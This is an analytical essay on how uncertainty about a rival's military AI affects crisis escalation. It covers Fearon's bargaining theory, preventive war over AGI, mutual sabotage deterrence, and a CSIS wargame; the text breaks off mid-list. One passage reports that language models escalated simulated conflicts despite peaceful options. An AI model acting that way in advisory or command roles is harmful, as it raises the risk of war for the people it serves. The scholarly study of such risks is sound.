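# Does Uncertainty About a Rival's AI Make Leaders Escalate or De-escalate in a Crisis? The Evidence from Tabletop Games, Theory and Cases

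## What a government may not know about a rival's AI, and how games study it

Governments in a military crisis always decide with incomplete knowledge of the other side. They estimate how many aircraft and missiles the rival has, how ready its forces are and how much its leaders care about the dispute. Armed forces now also use artificial intelligence (AI) to sort intelligence, warn of attack, propose targets and steer weapons, which is much harder for outsiders to observe. Researchers in international security disagree about whether a leader who does not know how good the rival's AI is would strike harder to be safe or hold back for fear of setting off something nobody understands. There is little direct evidence, and much of it comes from games in which people play out an invented crisis.

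Suppose that two nuclear-armed countries, Arvia and Belmar, quarrel over a strait. Belmar's navy turns back a merchant ship, and Arvia's cabinet must decide tonight whether to send patrol aircraft to see what else is moving. Arvia's intelligence service knows that Belmar bought software two years ago that combines radar, satellite and radio data into a single estimate of whether an attack is coming. The service does not know how Belmar uses that estimate. An officer may read it alongside five other reports and dismiss it, or the software may raise the alert level of the coastal missile batteries by itself, with a minister hearing about it afterwards. The patrol flight is routine if an officer reads the estimate, but it could put missiles on alert within minutes if the software controls the alert level.

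### Five information gaps

A government that doesn't know how good a rival's AI is may be uncertain about at least five different things, and intelligence that resolves one may not resolve the others.

Most basically, a government may not know whether a rival has a particular AI capability at all. An advance made inside a small data centre may be essentially impossible to see from outside, according to *AI and International Security* (2026), which Pruet, Makanju and colleagues wrote at the AI company OpenAI after interviewing senior national security figures. Arvia may therefore miss a capability that Belmar has, or spend the crisis afraid of one that Belmar has announced but does not have.

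Even if the system exists, its capability is hard to judge, partly because performance now depends on how much computing power the owner uses on each question. Since late 2024 developers have offered models that work through a problem at length before answering, and Pruet and colleagues note that many tasks that are impossible with little computing power become possible with enough. An agency that obtained a copy of Belmar's model and tested it with modest computing power could badly underrate it.

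A government may also not know how well a rival has integrated AI into its battle network, the linked sensors, communications, data processing, decision-makers and weapons through which a military fights. The same model matters far more at some points in that network than at others. Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, told Pruet and colleagues that AI's military impact depends mainly on how well a force assimilates it. He compared a force that cannot do so to a guest at a feast with his jaw wired shut. Arvia's cabinet cannot resolve its uncertainty about integration. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, varied this same uncertainty in the 2023 experiment behind its report *Algorithmic Stability*.

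A government may also not know how a rival's AI behaves under stress. A system that performs well in an exercise may fail when an enemy jams its sensors or feeds it false data. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) finds that even the most advanced models show critical reliability and safety gaps when tested under adversarial conditions. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) describes a 2024 experiment in which all five language models tested (the kind of software behind chatbots) escalated simulated conflicts, even when peaceful alternatives were available. Those were off-the-shelf models and are now old, so the result is weak evidence of what Belmar's system would do. But it makes it quite plausible that Belmar's own officers don't know either, in which case spying on them couldn't reveal the answer.

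The last thing a government may not know is how fast its rival's AI is improving. Arvia may know exactly what Belmar's AI can do today but not what it will be able to do by spring. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) raises the possibility that a lead of several months could bring a massive strategic advantage. Whether it would depends on how AI progresses. Pruet and colleagues describe two extremes, one in which capability rises gently as a country adds resources and one in which it jumps abruptly. In between they place "spiky" AI, which is extraordinary in a narrow field such as cyber operations and unremarkable elsewhere. A government cannot easily tell from outside which of these describes its rival's AI, and the rival may not know either.

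### Why missiles are easier to count

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) says that AI "escapes easy counting, unlike planes or missiles". A ballistic missile needs a silo, a launcher or a submarine. Its makers have to flight-test it where other countries' radars can detect it, and building another hundred takes factories and years. An engineer can copy an AI model as quickly as any other large file and replace it overnight with a better one. In satellite images, a data centre used for online shopping looks much like one used to plan air strikes.

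Analysts can count a country's chips and estimate its electricity use to find an upper limit on what it could run. Pruet and colleagues propose also tracking how much model output of a given quality a country can sustain, and how long it would need to redirect its computing to a national emergency. Both figures would be useful, but Arvia's cabinet couldn't use them to determine whether the software can raise an alert by itself.

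Test scores do not show how useful a rival's AI would be in combat either. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and a model can get the highest score in mathematics and still be useless to an air-defence crew if the crew distrust it or the enemy feeds it decoys. Rendall and colleagues consider current assessments imprecise, unrigorous and frequently off target even as measures of general ability, and they expect different governments to reach different conclusions about the balance of power as a result. Weapons are even harder to assess. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) argues that modern AI makes it more difficult to validate a weapon's performance in peacetime, and that uncertainty about the battlefield effect of autonomous weapons has already prompted several countries to invest heavily in them.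 Jack Shanahan, a retired US Air Force lieutenant general, told Pruet and colleagues that decision-makers are torn between claims that AI will end the human race and claims that it cannot add four-digit numbers.

### Escalation, deterrence and second strike

Escalation is a step that increases the intensity or scope of a conflict, and de-escalation is a step that reduces either. *Dangerous Thresholds* (Morgan and colleagues, 2008), a study for the US research organisation RAND, counts a step as escalation only if at least one of the parties sees it as crossing a significant threshold. Because thresholds depend on perception, two sides can place them differently. In 1995 NATO planners fired Tomahawk cruise missiles at an air-defence target in Bosnia because the missiles suited the task, but Serbian and Bosnian Serb leaders saw the first use of cruise missiles in that conflict as a major escalation.

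Strategists often picture escalation as a ladder, with normal peacetime on the lowest rung, shows of force and limited fighting above it, and an all-out nuclear exchange at the top. Herman Kahn's 1965 version had 44 rungs, more than half of which involved some use of nuclear weapons. The ladder lets game designers grade players' options from mild to severe, but it is misleading because some steps have no obvious order. For example, it is unclear whether bombing a city with ordinary explosives is worse than using poison gas on soldiers. Morgan and colleagues also point out that you cannot fall up a ladder, whereas escalating is usually easier than getting back. They prefer the image of a treacherous mountainside with the worst outcome at the bottom.

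Escalation is deliberate when leaders cross a threshold more or less knowingly, whether to gain an advantage, to avoid losing or to send a message. It is inadvertent when they intend the act but fail to see that the other side will treat it as crossing a line, as NATO did with the Tomahawks. It is accidental when nobody intended the act at all, as when a bomb hits the wrong building. Threats can discourage deliberate escalation but not inadvertent escalation, because leaders who do not realise they are about to cross a line need information instead.

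Ignorance about a rival's AI is most clearly dangerous when it leads a government to cross the rival's threshold by mistake. Arvia might jam a data link as a mild gesture, and Belmar, whose early warning runs through that link, might read the jamming as preparation for an attack. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* likewise argues that a rival's reaction to a strike on its AI infrastructure will depend on how integral the AI is to its forces. Better spying would only partly help, because Morgan and colleagues observe that a government's threshold is often unformed until the event occurs, and that even US leaders could not say in advance how they would respond to an attack on their satellites.

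Deterrence means convincing an adversary that an action would leave it worse off than holding back. A state can do this by threatening punishment or by what strategists call denial, which means showing that the action would fail. Reassurance also matters, because a rival that expects an attack whatever it does has little reason to hold back.

A second-strike force is a nuclear force that can survive an enemy's attack and still retaliate. The standard example is missile submarines, which are valuable because they are hard to find. A state without such a force may feel that it must use its weapons or lose them. AI might help an attacker find submarines and mobile launchers, or disable the command systems behind them. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, add that the mere impression of such a capability might undermine deterrence. The political scientist James Fearon,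 whom Rendall and colleagues cite, thinks countermeasures could thwart these methods even if the attacker had AI far beyond human ability. He may be right about the engineering, but a government would be reassured only if it believed his argument during a crisis.

### How the games work

Crises between nuclear powers are rare, nobody can rerun one, and advanced AI has not yet been central to any. Researchers who want to know how leaders would behave therefore generate their own data, often with a tabletop game, or wargame. The players read a briefing on the background, the military balance and their government's aims. They debate how to respond, sometimes in assigned roles such as defence minister, then state a response in their own words or choose one from a menu. The organisers announce what the rival does next, and another round begins. *Wargaming for International Relations research*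 (Lin-Greenberg, Pauly and Schneider, 2022) defines a wargame by four features: human players, an immersive scenario, rules, and consequences that give the players a reason to care (quoted in Tecott's review of the article). Schneider later conceded in a Hoover Institution interview that this definition does not match how people have historically used the word.

Most wargames have been exploratory: organisers run them to draw out issues and reasoning, without a comparison group. Proud Prophet, a US game held in 1983, ended in a simulated nuclear exchange that shocked the participants. According to *Play to prevent* (Rautenbach, 2025), the game contributed to a shift in US policy away from the belief that leaders could control nuclear escalation. A single exploratory game can reveal a danger that planners had overlooked, but it cannot show which feature of the scenario or which forceful participant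 produced the ending.

An experimental game provides the missing comparison. Several groups might play the crisis in the strait, half of them with a briefing that includes a paragraph on how widely Belmar uses AI in its warning and command systems. The other half would get the same briefing, but with that paragraph replaced by the word "unknown". Each version is a treatment. If the organisers assign players at random, hawks and technology sceptics should be spread roughly evenly between the two versions, and the organisers can attribute any difference in how the groups play that is too large to be chance to the paragraph.

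Randomisation is an improvement over Proud Prophet, but it has limits. With only fifteen people on each side, chance can still put most of the hawks on one side. Players in the same room also influence one another, so thirty people in two rooms provide less evidence than thirty people deciding alone. For the same reasons, a small game that finds no difference doesn't show that none exists. Randomisation also doesn't show whether a real cabinet would react as the players did.

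Designers also have to trade off analytical usefulness, realism and player engagement against one another, according to *Wargames as Data* (Reddie, Booth and colleagues, 2023). Each extra option for players makes the game richer, but the designer then needs more players to detect a difference. Designers use invented countries to keep out prejudices about real ones, but this works imperfectly. In SIGNAL, a nuclear game that these researchers worked on, players treated the large country at the top of an unlabelled map as Russia and the region to its west as Europe. Reddie and colleagues still favour games over the alternatives for many such problems. Survey respondents face almost no consequences for their answers, and mathematical models that assume rational actors can produce "perfect, but perfectly inhuman results".

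Many experimental games, including the one at CSIS, use a scripted rival. Designers call this a one-and-a-half-sided game if the players do not know about the script. Every group faces the same provocations in the same order, which makes their choices comparable. With two live teams, an aggressive opponent could lead one group into a situation that no other group faced. But in a scripted game, nothing the players do in the first round changes the second. Reddie and colleagues worry that this mutes the consequences of the players' decisions and may weaken their engagement. It is a bigger problem for studying restraint, because the rival escalates even when a group tries to calm it, so the game cannot show whether the attempt would have worked.

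### Three meanings of "escalate"

A report that players "escalated" may refer to the action they chose, such as a broad strike instead of a limited one. It may also refer to the risk they perceived, usually measured by a rating of how likely their move was to lead to something worse, or to whether the conflict actually grew.

Chosen actions, perceived risks and outcomes can change separately. A minister may order a heavier strike believing it will end the fighting sooner, so the force increases while the perceived risk stays the same or falls. In the last round of the CSIS game, the two groups chose different levels of conventional force but did not differ measurably in the nuclear risk they perceived. In 1995, NATO's planners did not see their choice of missile as escalatory, but the other side took it as a new stage of the war. Researchers can record chosen actions and perceived risks in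 a scripted game, but to study outcomes they need a rival who is free to respond.

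## Why ignorance could push leaders either way

Political scientists had a theory of how missing information leads to war long before anyone applied it to AI. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) starts from the observation that war is wasteful, because both sides would have done better to agree at the outset to whatever terms the war ends on. An explanation of war therefore has to show why the two governments failed to find a deal they both preferred, and not only that a leader expected to gain from fighting.

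Fearon illustrates this with two people who can share $100 if they agree on a split. If they fight instead, each pays $20 and has a 50% chance of winning the whole sum. Fighting is worth $30 to each on average, so both do better under any split that gives each more than $30. These splits make up the bargaining range, which exists because fighting costs something. Its width is the sum of the two sides' costs, here $40.

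The range vanishes if the two people are too optimistic. If each is certain of winning, each values the fight at $80, and no split of $100 can give them both that much. In general, no deal is possible when the two sides' estimates of their own chances add up to more than 100% plus their combined costs. Fearon's example is the 1904 war between Russia and Japan. Russian leaders were almost sure that they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put his own side's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Japan had a much better intelligence service and knew how far its army had improved. It would have compromised if Russia had been willing to, but it couldn't correct Russia's mistake. The Russians had no reason to believe Japan's claims about the quality of its troops, and explaining the plan of attack would have ruined it.

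Fearon concludes that a lack of information can cause war only if something also stops the better-informed side from sharing what it knows, and he thinks this is usually an incentive to mislead. Governments exaggerate their strength to get better terms, or hide it so that the enemy cannot prepare. Both incentives apply to AI. Belmar would like Arvia to think that Belmar's warning software is excellent. But if Belmar has a model that can find submarines, it would want to hide the model so that Arvia does not move its submarines.

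### A worked example

Suppose control of the strait is worth 1 to each country and a war would do 0.1 worth of damage to each. Belmar would win with probability 0.4 if its military AI is weak and 0.7 if it is strong. Belmar knows which, but Arvia does not. Arvia proposes a division, and Belmar either accepts it or fights. With weak AI, Belmar expects 0.3 from a war (0.4 minus 0.1 for the damage), so it accepts any share of at least 0.3. With strong AI, it accepts only a share of at least 0.6.

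| Arvia offers Belmar | If Belmar's AI is weak | If Belmar's AI is strong |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | Peace; Arvia keeps 0.4 | Peace; Arvia keeps 0.4 |
| 0.3 | Peace; Arvia keeps 0.7 | War; Arvia expects 0.2 |

Let q be the probability the Arvian cabinet assigns to Belmar's AI being strong. The low offer is worth 0.7(1 − q) + 0.2q on average, or 0.7 − 0.5q, and the high offer is worth 0.4 for certain, so the low offer is better when q is below 0.6. A cabinet that thinks there is a 30% chance of strong AI should make the low offer and accept a 30% risk of war. A cabinet that thinks the chance is 70% should give Belmar 0.6 and run no risk of war. Neither cabinet knows whether Belmar's AI is strong, and they behave differently only because they started with different beliefs.

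Small changes in belief can have large effects near the cut-off. At 55% the cabinet still makes the low offer, even though it thinks war is more likely than peace, but at 65% it gives way completely.

The cut-off depends on how much AI matters and how much war costs. It equals the difference that strong AI makes to Belmar's chances (0.3), divided by the sum of that difference and both sides' war costs (0.3 + 0.2). If strong AI raised Belmar's chances to 0.9 instead of 0.7, Arvia should gamble up to a probability of about 71%, because securing peace would mean giving away most of the strait. If war cost each side 0.25, the cut-off would drop to 37.5%. Leaders who face a nuclear-armed rival, against whom war would cost more, should therefore be much more willing to concede than in the original example.

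In this model, ignorance is much less dangerous when both sides share it. Suppose Belmar's own officers do not know whether their AI will work under fire, and both governments think the chances are even. Both then put Belmar's probability of winning at 0.55. Belmar accepts 0.45, Arvia keeps 0.55 and nobody fights. If only Belmar knew whether the AI would work, Arvia, still thinking the chances were even, would make the low offer and run a 50% risk of war. So uncertainty about how an AI system behaves under stress, which its owners may share, should worry us less than uncertainty about how far Belmar has built AI into its forces, which Belmar can find out from those forces. This assumes that two governments with the same evidence draw the same conclusion. Fearon notes that complex technology may lead analysts to different conclusions even then, and Rendall and colleagues expect such disagreement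 over AI.

Arvia cannot find out how strong Belmar's AI is by asking, because Belmar would say it was strong even if it were weak. Fearon proves that in this kind of model an announcement that carries no expense or risk leaves the risk of war unchanged, at least if the other side doesn't choose its demands at random. To convince Arvia that its AI is strong, Belmar would need to send a costly signal, meaning an act too expensive or risky for a weaker state to copy.

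Fearon himself gives a reason to doubt that leaders think about military strength in this way. If hidden capabilities often mattered, leaders in a crisis should sometimes take a rival's toughness as evidence that the rival is stronger than they had supposed. He knew of no clear case of this. Leaders often revised their view of a rival's willingness to fight, but apparently not of its chances of winning. This is a problem for applying the model to AI, where capability is the main thing that outsiders cannot see.

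### When the rival will be stronger later

In the example so far, a pessimistic Arvia gives way. Suppose instead that Belmar's AI is weak today, that both governments know this, and that it will be strong next year. If Arvia waits, it will have to offer Belmar 0.6 next year and keep 0.4. If it fights now, it has a 60% chance of winning and loses 0.1 from the fighting, so it expects 0.5, which is better than waiting. In this simple model, a preventive attack is the better choice whenever the shift in the odds (here 0.3) is larger than both sides' combined losses from fighting (0.2).

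The two governments could instead settle today, with Belmar taking 0.3 for good. Belmar would sign, but it could demand more once it was strong, and no court could stop it. Fearon calls this a commitment problem. It can arise without ignorance, even when both governments agree about who is stronger now and who soon will be. In Fearon's account, the declining state fights to avoid the peace it would have to accept later, even if it doesn't fear an attack.

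Fearon's own model is more elaborate. The two states divide the prize afresh in every period, for ever, and the rising state makes the demands. Let p₁ be the rising state's chance of winning now, p₂ its chance from the next period on, c the declining state's cost of war, and δ the weight that leaders give to the next period relative to this one, between 0 and 1. The declining state should attack if

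δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)².

Only the declining state's war costs matter here, because the rising state's demands leave the declining state no share of what peace saves. With a discount factor (δ) of 0.9 and a war cost (c) of 0.1, an expected rise in the rising state's chance of winning from 0.4 to 0.45 would be enough to make the declining state attack. It would pay for the war once, but under peace it would lose part of the prize in every later period. Governments do not attack over every five-point shift. Fearon argues more modestly that fear of Russia's growth made German leaders much more willing to risk war in 1914, but probably did not produce the war without other causes such as hidden intentions.

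A state has a stronger motive to attack a rival preventively when it can't observe the rival's progress. We can return to the simple version and assume that Belmar's AI improves by next year with probability r. If Arvia expects to see the result, it can wait and then make the right offer, which is worth 0.7 − 0.3r on average. Attacking now is worth 0.5, so it is better only if r is above two thirds. If Arvia expects to be just as blind next year, waiting is worth less, because it will have to choose between offering too much and gambling on a smaller offer. Attacking now is then better once r is above 0.4.

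Pessimism about a rival's AI can favor either backing down or attacking, depending on when the leader thinks the AI becomes strong. A leader who thinks it is probably strong already should concede, while one who thinks it is weak now but probably about to become strong has a reason to strike.

### Would anyone attack to stop AGI?

Most writing on preventive attack and AI concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most kinds of mental work. If AGI would transform the balance of power, it is the sort of large, foreseeable shift on which the preventive argument depends. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) assess this risk in three scenarios, using a framework of variables that affect it. They judge the probability of war to be low in absolute terms, but find war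 more likely as an attempt to preserve a monopoly on AGI than as an attempt to prevent one.

The bargaining model helps explain that ordering, even though the state without AGI looks more desperate. A state that already has AGI knows the technology works, may expect to win with few losses, and can see that its advantage will disappear when others catch up. A state trying to prevent a monopoly has to attack based on a guess about a rival's progress. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's two mechanisms to AI that surpasses people and reaches a more pessimistic conclusion. It finds a significant risk of war before one state develops such AI, mainly because of the commitment problem.

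Fearon himself doubts that the shift would be so large. In his essay in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, he expects countermeasures to keep every country vulnerable to nuclear attack. For example, a threatened state could cut its command systems off from outside networks, pick its moves at random, or smuggle small nuclear devices into the attacker's cities. Even a state without AGI would be dangerous to invade if it could still destroy some of the invader's cities.

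In the model, this means that war remains ruinous however AI changes the odds. If war cost each side 0.5, the combined cost would be 1, which is the largest possible change in the probability of winning, so preventive war would never be worthwhile. I find Fearon's case quite strong for deliberate invasion, but it has less force for covert sabotage, which costs the attacker far less and which the attacker may be able to deny.

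Leaders would also have to believe Fearon's case, as Karl Mueller stresses in the same collection, according to its editors. Brundage's essay similarly warns that a state might feel it had to strike first if it believed a rival was about to neutralise its nuclear deterrent.

### Mutual assured AI malfunction

The best-known proposal for managing this danger relies on the threat of sabotage. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that if a rival races towards AI that could dominate them, great powers will disable the project by covertly degrading its training runs or, if necessary, physically attacking its data centres. Since every power knows this, they argue, none should dare to bid openly for dominance. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, by analogy with the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

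In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr restates objections he first made with his RAND colleagues Rehman and Mueller. They argue that the threat of sabotage is not credible, because neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. A country that expected sabotage might also race faster, hoping to finish before it happened. But the central difficulty is observing a rival's progress. There is no obvious threshold at which a rival's AI becomes intolerable, and intelligence about its progress is unlikely to be good enough to justify starting a war. Each side would study the other's laboratories with near paranoia, producing what the three critics call a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

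The critics here draw opposite conclusions from ignorance. They argue that intelligence is too poor to justify a war, which implies that leaders should hold back, but also that poor intelligence creates a hair trigger, which implies that leaders should strike early. Both could be true of different leaders, or of the same leader in calm periods and in a crisis, but the critics don't establish which effect will dominate. The calculation above suggests that it depends on whether leaders expect better intelligence later. MAIM looks most workable where each side can watch the other approach a recognisable line, and most dangerous where neither side can.

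Mazarr argues that no single moment in AI progress would offer total dominance or justify an attack to prevent it, because progress will come in many uneven steps spread over years and will reach different fields at different times. If so, a government may lose less at each step than it would in a war, which would weaken the case for attacking. But a leader who looks beyond the next step to the total decline could still have a reason to attack. Mazarr also says that neither government currently seems to expect a sudden strategic defeat. He proposes that each promise not to attack the other's AI programme, while improving its intelligence gathering, keeping up in AI and making its society and data centres harder to cripple.

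### Reasons to hold back

Ignorance can also restrain leaders directly, most simply because many people dislike gambling with things they cannot bear to lose. The worked example assumed that Arvia cares only about averages. A risk-averse cabinet would take the certain 0.4 at lower values of q, and Fearon notes that risk aversion widens the range of deals that both sides prefer to war. He also notes that weapons that make total victory and total defeat more likely, and stalemate less likely, can make war less attractive to both sides because leaders care most about survival. A rival's unknown AI might have this effect if nobody can rule out either that it would collapse on the first day or that it would shut down the other side's command system.

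The opposite holds if AI mainly helps whoever attacks first, for example by blinding the other side's sensors. Fearon compares this to two gunslingers who would each rather live in peace than duel, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. No peaceful deal is stable if striking first, rather than being struck first, raises a state's chance of winning by more than the combined costs of war. Leaders who don't know what the rival's AI does cannot tell which of these situations they are in.

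Waiting is also valuable if better information is coming. In the worked example, learning the truth before making an offer would be worth 0.06 to a cabinet that starts at 30%, and 0.12, the maximum, to a cabinet at the cut-off of 60%. The governments closest to switching their decision therefore gain the most from waiting. But waiting for information helps only if the information arrives and stays true. If Belmar can replace its model overnight, last week's answer may be useless, and in the preventive case Belmar grows stronger while Arvia waits.

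A weaker state may exploit this uncertainty by staying vague about its capability, which strategists call deterrence by ambiguity. If Arvia thinks Belmar's AI is probably strong, a Belmar with weak AI gets 0.6, compared with 0.3 if Arvia knew the truth. Belmar therefore has good reason to keep inspectors out, as Iraq did when it left its enemies guessing about its weapons. The tactic works only if the rival believes the capability already exists. If the programme looks unfinished, vagueness may provoke the attack it was meant to deter.

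### The security dilemma

Ignorance may raise tension even if nobody demands anything. In the security dilemma, a state takes a step for its own safety, its neighbour can't tell whether the step is defensive and arms in response, and both end up less safe. Sarah Kreps argues in an essay that AI makes this dilemma worse because outsiders can't count AI the way they count missiles. She compares the present to the years from 1945 to 1962, when deep uncertainty between the United States and the Soviet Union led to crises in Berlin, Korea and Cuba.

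Kreps argues that if ambiguity is the danger, a quick and fairly open race to AGI would be safer than a slow and secret one, because the ambiguous period would be shorter. AGI could then help by forecasting how each side would interpret the other's moves. She assumes moderate transparency, where governments can see things like test results and how much computing power each country uses. She admits that a state may be worse off if it opens up and its rival doesn't.

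Fearon's commitment problem is a more serious difficulty for her argument. Transparency helps with hidden information, but a preventive war can break out between governments that understand each other perfectly. If Arvia can see that Belmar will have AGI by the summer, it still has a motive to attack and now knows how long it has to do so.

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) describes how uncertainty about capabilities and intentions pushes all sides to escalate for fear of being exploited. In the paper's mathematical model, however, two countries have identical information and may still race when both would prefer to slow down together, because of the reward for being first. The model also concerns how fast countries develop AI, and a country can speed up its research without taking military action. Fearon objected more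 generally that security-dilemma arguments rarely explain why two frightened governments couldn't escape the dilemma by talking to each other.

### False certainty

A competing view is that AI makes crises more dangerous by making leaders overconfident, and that the important system is the leader's own. Software that combines intelligence reports and simulates the enemy's next moves may give a cabinet a fluent, precise estimate of something that nobody knows. People tend to defer to automated advice even when other evidence contradicts it, and under time pressure they have less chance to check it. Several models may also agree because they learned from similar data, and a minister could easily mistake that agreement for independent confirmation.

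The worked example shows how much harm this could do. Suppose the evidence supports a 65% chance that Belmar's AI is strong. A cabinet that understood this would concede and avoid war. If its software reports 20%, the cabinet makes the low offer and faces a 65% risk of a war it thinks unlikely. If the software instead overestimates the chance, Arvia could offer 0.6 when Belmar would have accepted 0.3. If it overestimates how strong Belmar's AI will be next year, Arvia could attack a country that was never going to overtake it.

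Kreps expects advanced AI to reduce misperception, but she accepts that governments might treat its output as neutral truth and compound their mistakes. Arvia may therefore be both ignorant of Belmar's AI and overconfident because it trusts its own. Better intelligence helps with the ignorance but may not correct the overconfidence, because Arvia's cabinet may feed the new reports into the same software.

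### What a game should show

These theories predict different results in a tabletop game, provided that the organisers vary the right thing.

| Theory | What the organisers would vary | What players should do |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining with hidden information | Whether players know how good the rival's AI is | With no information, press harder if they guess that it is weak and concede if they guess that it is strong |
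| Preventive attack | Whether the AI is strong now or soon will be | Use more force if the improvement is still to come, especially if they don't expect to be able to observe it |
| Fear of the unknown and the value of waiting | Whether players know how good the AI is, and whether they can delay | With no information, use less force and delay more, whatever they guess |
| Deterrence by ambiguity | Hints of a strong system, or proof of a weak one | Challenge the rival less after the hints |
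| Security dilemma | Whether players can tell defensive AI from offensive AI | If they can't, raise alerts and deploy forces in response to each other |
| False certainty | Whether players' own AI adviser sounds sure or doubtful | With the sure adviser, decide faster and more confidently without being right more often |

Comparing only "known" with "unknown" makes it hard to distinguish the first of these theories from no effect. If half the players in the "unknown" group assume the rival's AI is weak and push harder, while the other half assume it is strong and back off, the group's average may be the same as if none of them had considered the rival's AI. The organisers would have to ask players, before they choose, what they believe about the rival's AI, and then measure how much their choices vary. A scripted rival is adequate for testing most of the theories in the table, but testing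 the security dilemma requires two sides that can frighten each other.

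## The CSIS experiment: rival AI known or unknown

In early 2023 the Futures Lab at CSIS put 29 players through a crisis between two nuclear powers and told only some of them how far the rival had built AI into its security institutions. Benjamin Jensen, Yasir Atalan and Jose Macias, who reported the results in *Algorithmic Stability*, doubted the common claim that military AI makes crises less stable. They thought people who made this claim had relied on literature reviews, imagined scenarios and illustrative games, and had overlooked that software might calm a crisis by reducing uncertainty.

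The two groups behaved alike on most measures. In the last round, after the rival had bombed the players' bases, those who did not know about its AI retaliated harder. CSIS concludes that ignorance about a rival's algorithms makes escalation more likely once fighting has begun. That may be right, but the experiment was very small, and the two groups may have differed in more than what they knew.

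### The crisis

The players represented Green State, which has a treaty with a small ally, Orange State. Orange has a maritime territorial dispute with Purple State, Green's long-standing rival. Green and Purple both have nuclear weapons and second-strike forces. CSIS adapted the game from Corcyra, an earlier exercise about competition and cyber escalation, and invented the countries so that players would bring fewer of their opinions about China and the United States to the game.

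All the players had at least ten years of experience in national security. The organisers divided them at random into two groups, which met in separate rooms with a facilitator. Both groups received the same account of the crisis and the military balance, and the same policy aims, which were to deter Purple from acting against Orange while limiting the risk of a wider war. Only the intelligence estimate of Purple's AI differed. The known group learned how extensive Purple's AI was compared with Green's. The unknown group learned that Purple had military AI, but not how Purple had integrated it into its decision-making.

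The CSIS text mentions no forecast of how fast Purple's AI would improve, so the game does not test the motive for preventive attack.

Purple followed a hidden script and escalated in each round whatever the players did. Round 1 was a stand-off without fighting. Each player picked three measures from a menu of 24 "flexible deterrent options", the military term for steps short of combat that warn a rival off. The menu had six options of each type (diplomatic, informational, military and economic), graded from 1 (mildest) to 6 (most escalatory).

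In round 2 Purple fired about 40 cruise missiles at an airfield and a naval base in Orange. Orange intercepted half. The rest damaged a frigate, destroyed an ammunition depot and two patrol aircraft, and killed as many as 20 Orange personnel and four military advisers from Green. Purple described the attack as limited and promised broader ones if either country responded. Each player then recommended a military response and named the layer of Purple's battle network it should affect: sensors, communications, data processing, decision-making or "effectors" (weapons).

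Round 3 was a full conventional war. Purple attacked Orange's leaders and major bases, and Orange lost over 30% of its military power and half of its critical civilian infrastructure for water, energy and telecommunications. Purple also struck Green's intelligence satellites, early-warning radars, bomber airfields and the ports that support its submarines. Green lost a tenth of its air and naval forces, and Purple threatened to use nuclear weapons if Green struck again. The players again chose a military response and a target.

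### What the two groups chose

The organisers compared the groups on the measures below. A difference is conventionally called statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least as large less than 5% of the time.

| Round | Measure | Known group | Unknown group | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mix of diplomatic, informational, military and economic steps | Over 60% of players chose "multiple" kinds | Over 60% of players chose "multiple" kinds | No |
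| 1 | Average forcefulness, from 1 to 6 | Similar | Similar | No |
| 1 | Choices at level 1 | 10 | 4 | Noted as a pattern |
| 1 | Choices at level 3 | 14 (36%) | 23 (60%) | Noted as a pattern |
| 2 and 3 | Layer of the battle network targeted | Leaned towards decision-making | Leaned towards weapons | No |
| 2 | Perceived risk | Limited conventional retaliation | Limited conventional retaliation | No |
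| 3 | Perceived risk | Conventional strikes on nuclear forces | Conventional strikes on nuclear forces | No |
| 3 | Strength of conventional response | Limited strikes | More aggressive strikes | Yes |

CSIS reads the first result as a sign that experienced officials combine several instruments of power whatever they know about the rival's AI, and stresses that no player relied on one kind alone. That is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a player who picked three of the 24 options at random would get three of the same kind only about 4% of the time. In a group of 29 such players, there is about a one-in-three chance that nobody would. The figure of over 60% is more informative if "multiple" means three different kinds, since random picking would produce that about 43% of the time. "Multiple" cannot mean two or more kinds, because the figure would then have been 100%.

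In round 1, the two groups distributed their choices differently, which the averages don't show. The known group made more than twice as many choices at the mildest level as the unknown group did, mostly diplomacy and intelligence gathering. CSIS explains that these players expected a network full of AI to pick up weak signals, so they saw no need for stronger ones. The unknown group's choices clustered at level 3. The organisers interpret this as probing, or taking a moderately forceful step partly to learn how the rival reacts.

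The unknown group's choices bunched near the middle. If this clustering is real, it doesn't fit the bargaining model well, because in that model different guesses about the rival's AI should spread players' choices out. The players may have been probing, since a medium-sized step might provoke an informative reaction without starting a war. But people who don't know what to do also tend to pick the middle of a scale, and the counts alone don't show which explanation is right.

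In the later rounds, the known group talked about attacking Purple's decision-making layer, for example by deceiving the software that helps its leaders interpret a crisis. They hoped this would slow the crisis and stop Purple retaliating at machine speed. CSIS is inconsistent about the processing layer. It says the group preferred to target both processing and decision-making, but then says they wanted to limit attacks on processing, because large data centres often share sites with civilian energy and telecommunications and hitting them could kill civilians.

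The unknown group preferred to destroy weapons. They couldn't tell which parts of Purple's decision-making mattered, but they knew that a destroyed missile launcher could not fire back. They considered cyber attacks but preferred a physical strike because it was quick and visible. Some worried that cutting Purple's communications would leave its software working from outdated information and giving its leaders worse advice. These are plausible reasons for choosing different targets, although the groups' recorded choices did not differ significantly.

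The risk ratings are harder to interpret. CSIS asked how likely each response was to trigger nuclear escalation, but the six possible answers describe kinds of outcome:

1. no risk
2. a limited conventional confrontation
3. conventional strikes to degrade nuclear forces
4. a limited nuclear attack
5. a large-scale nuclear attack on nuclear forces
6. a large-scale nuclear attack on civilian targets

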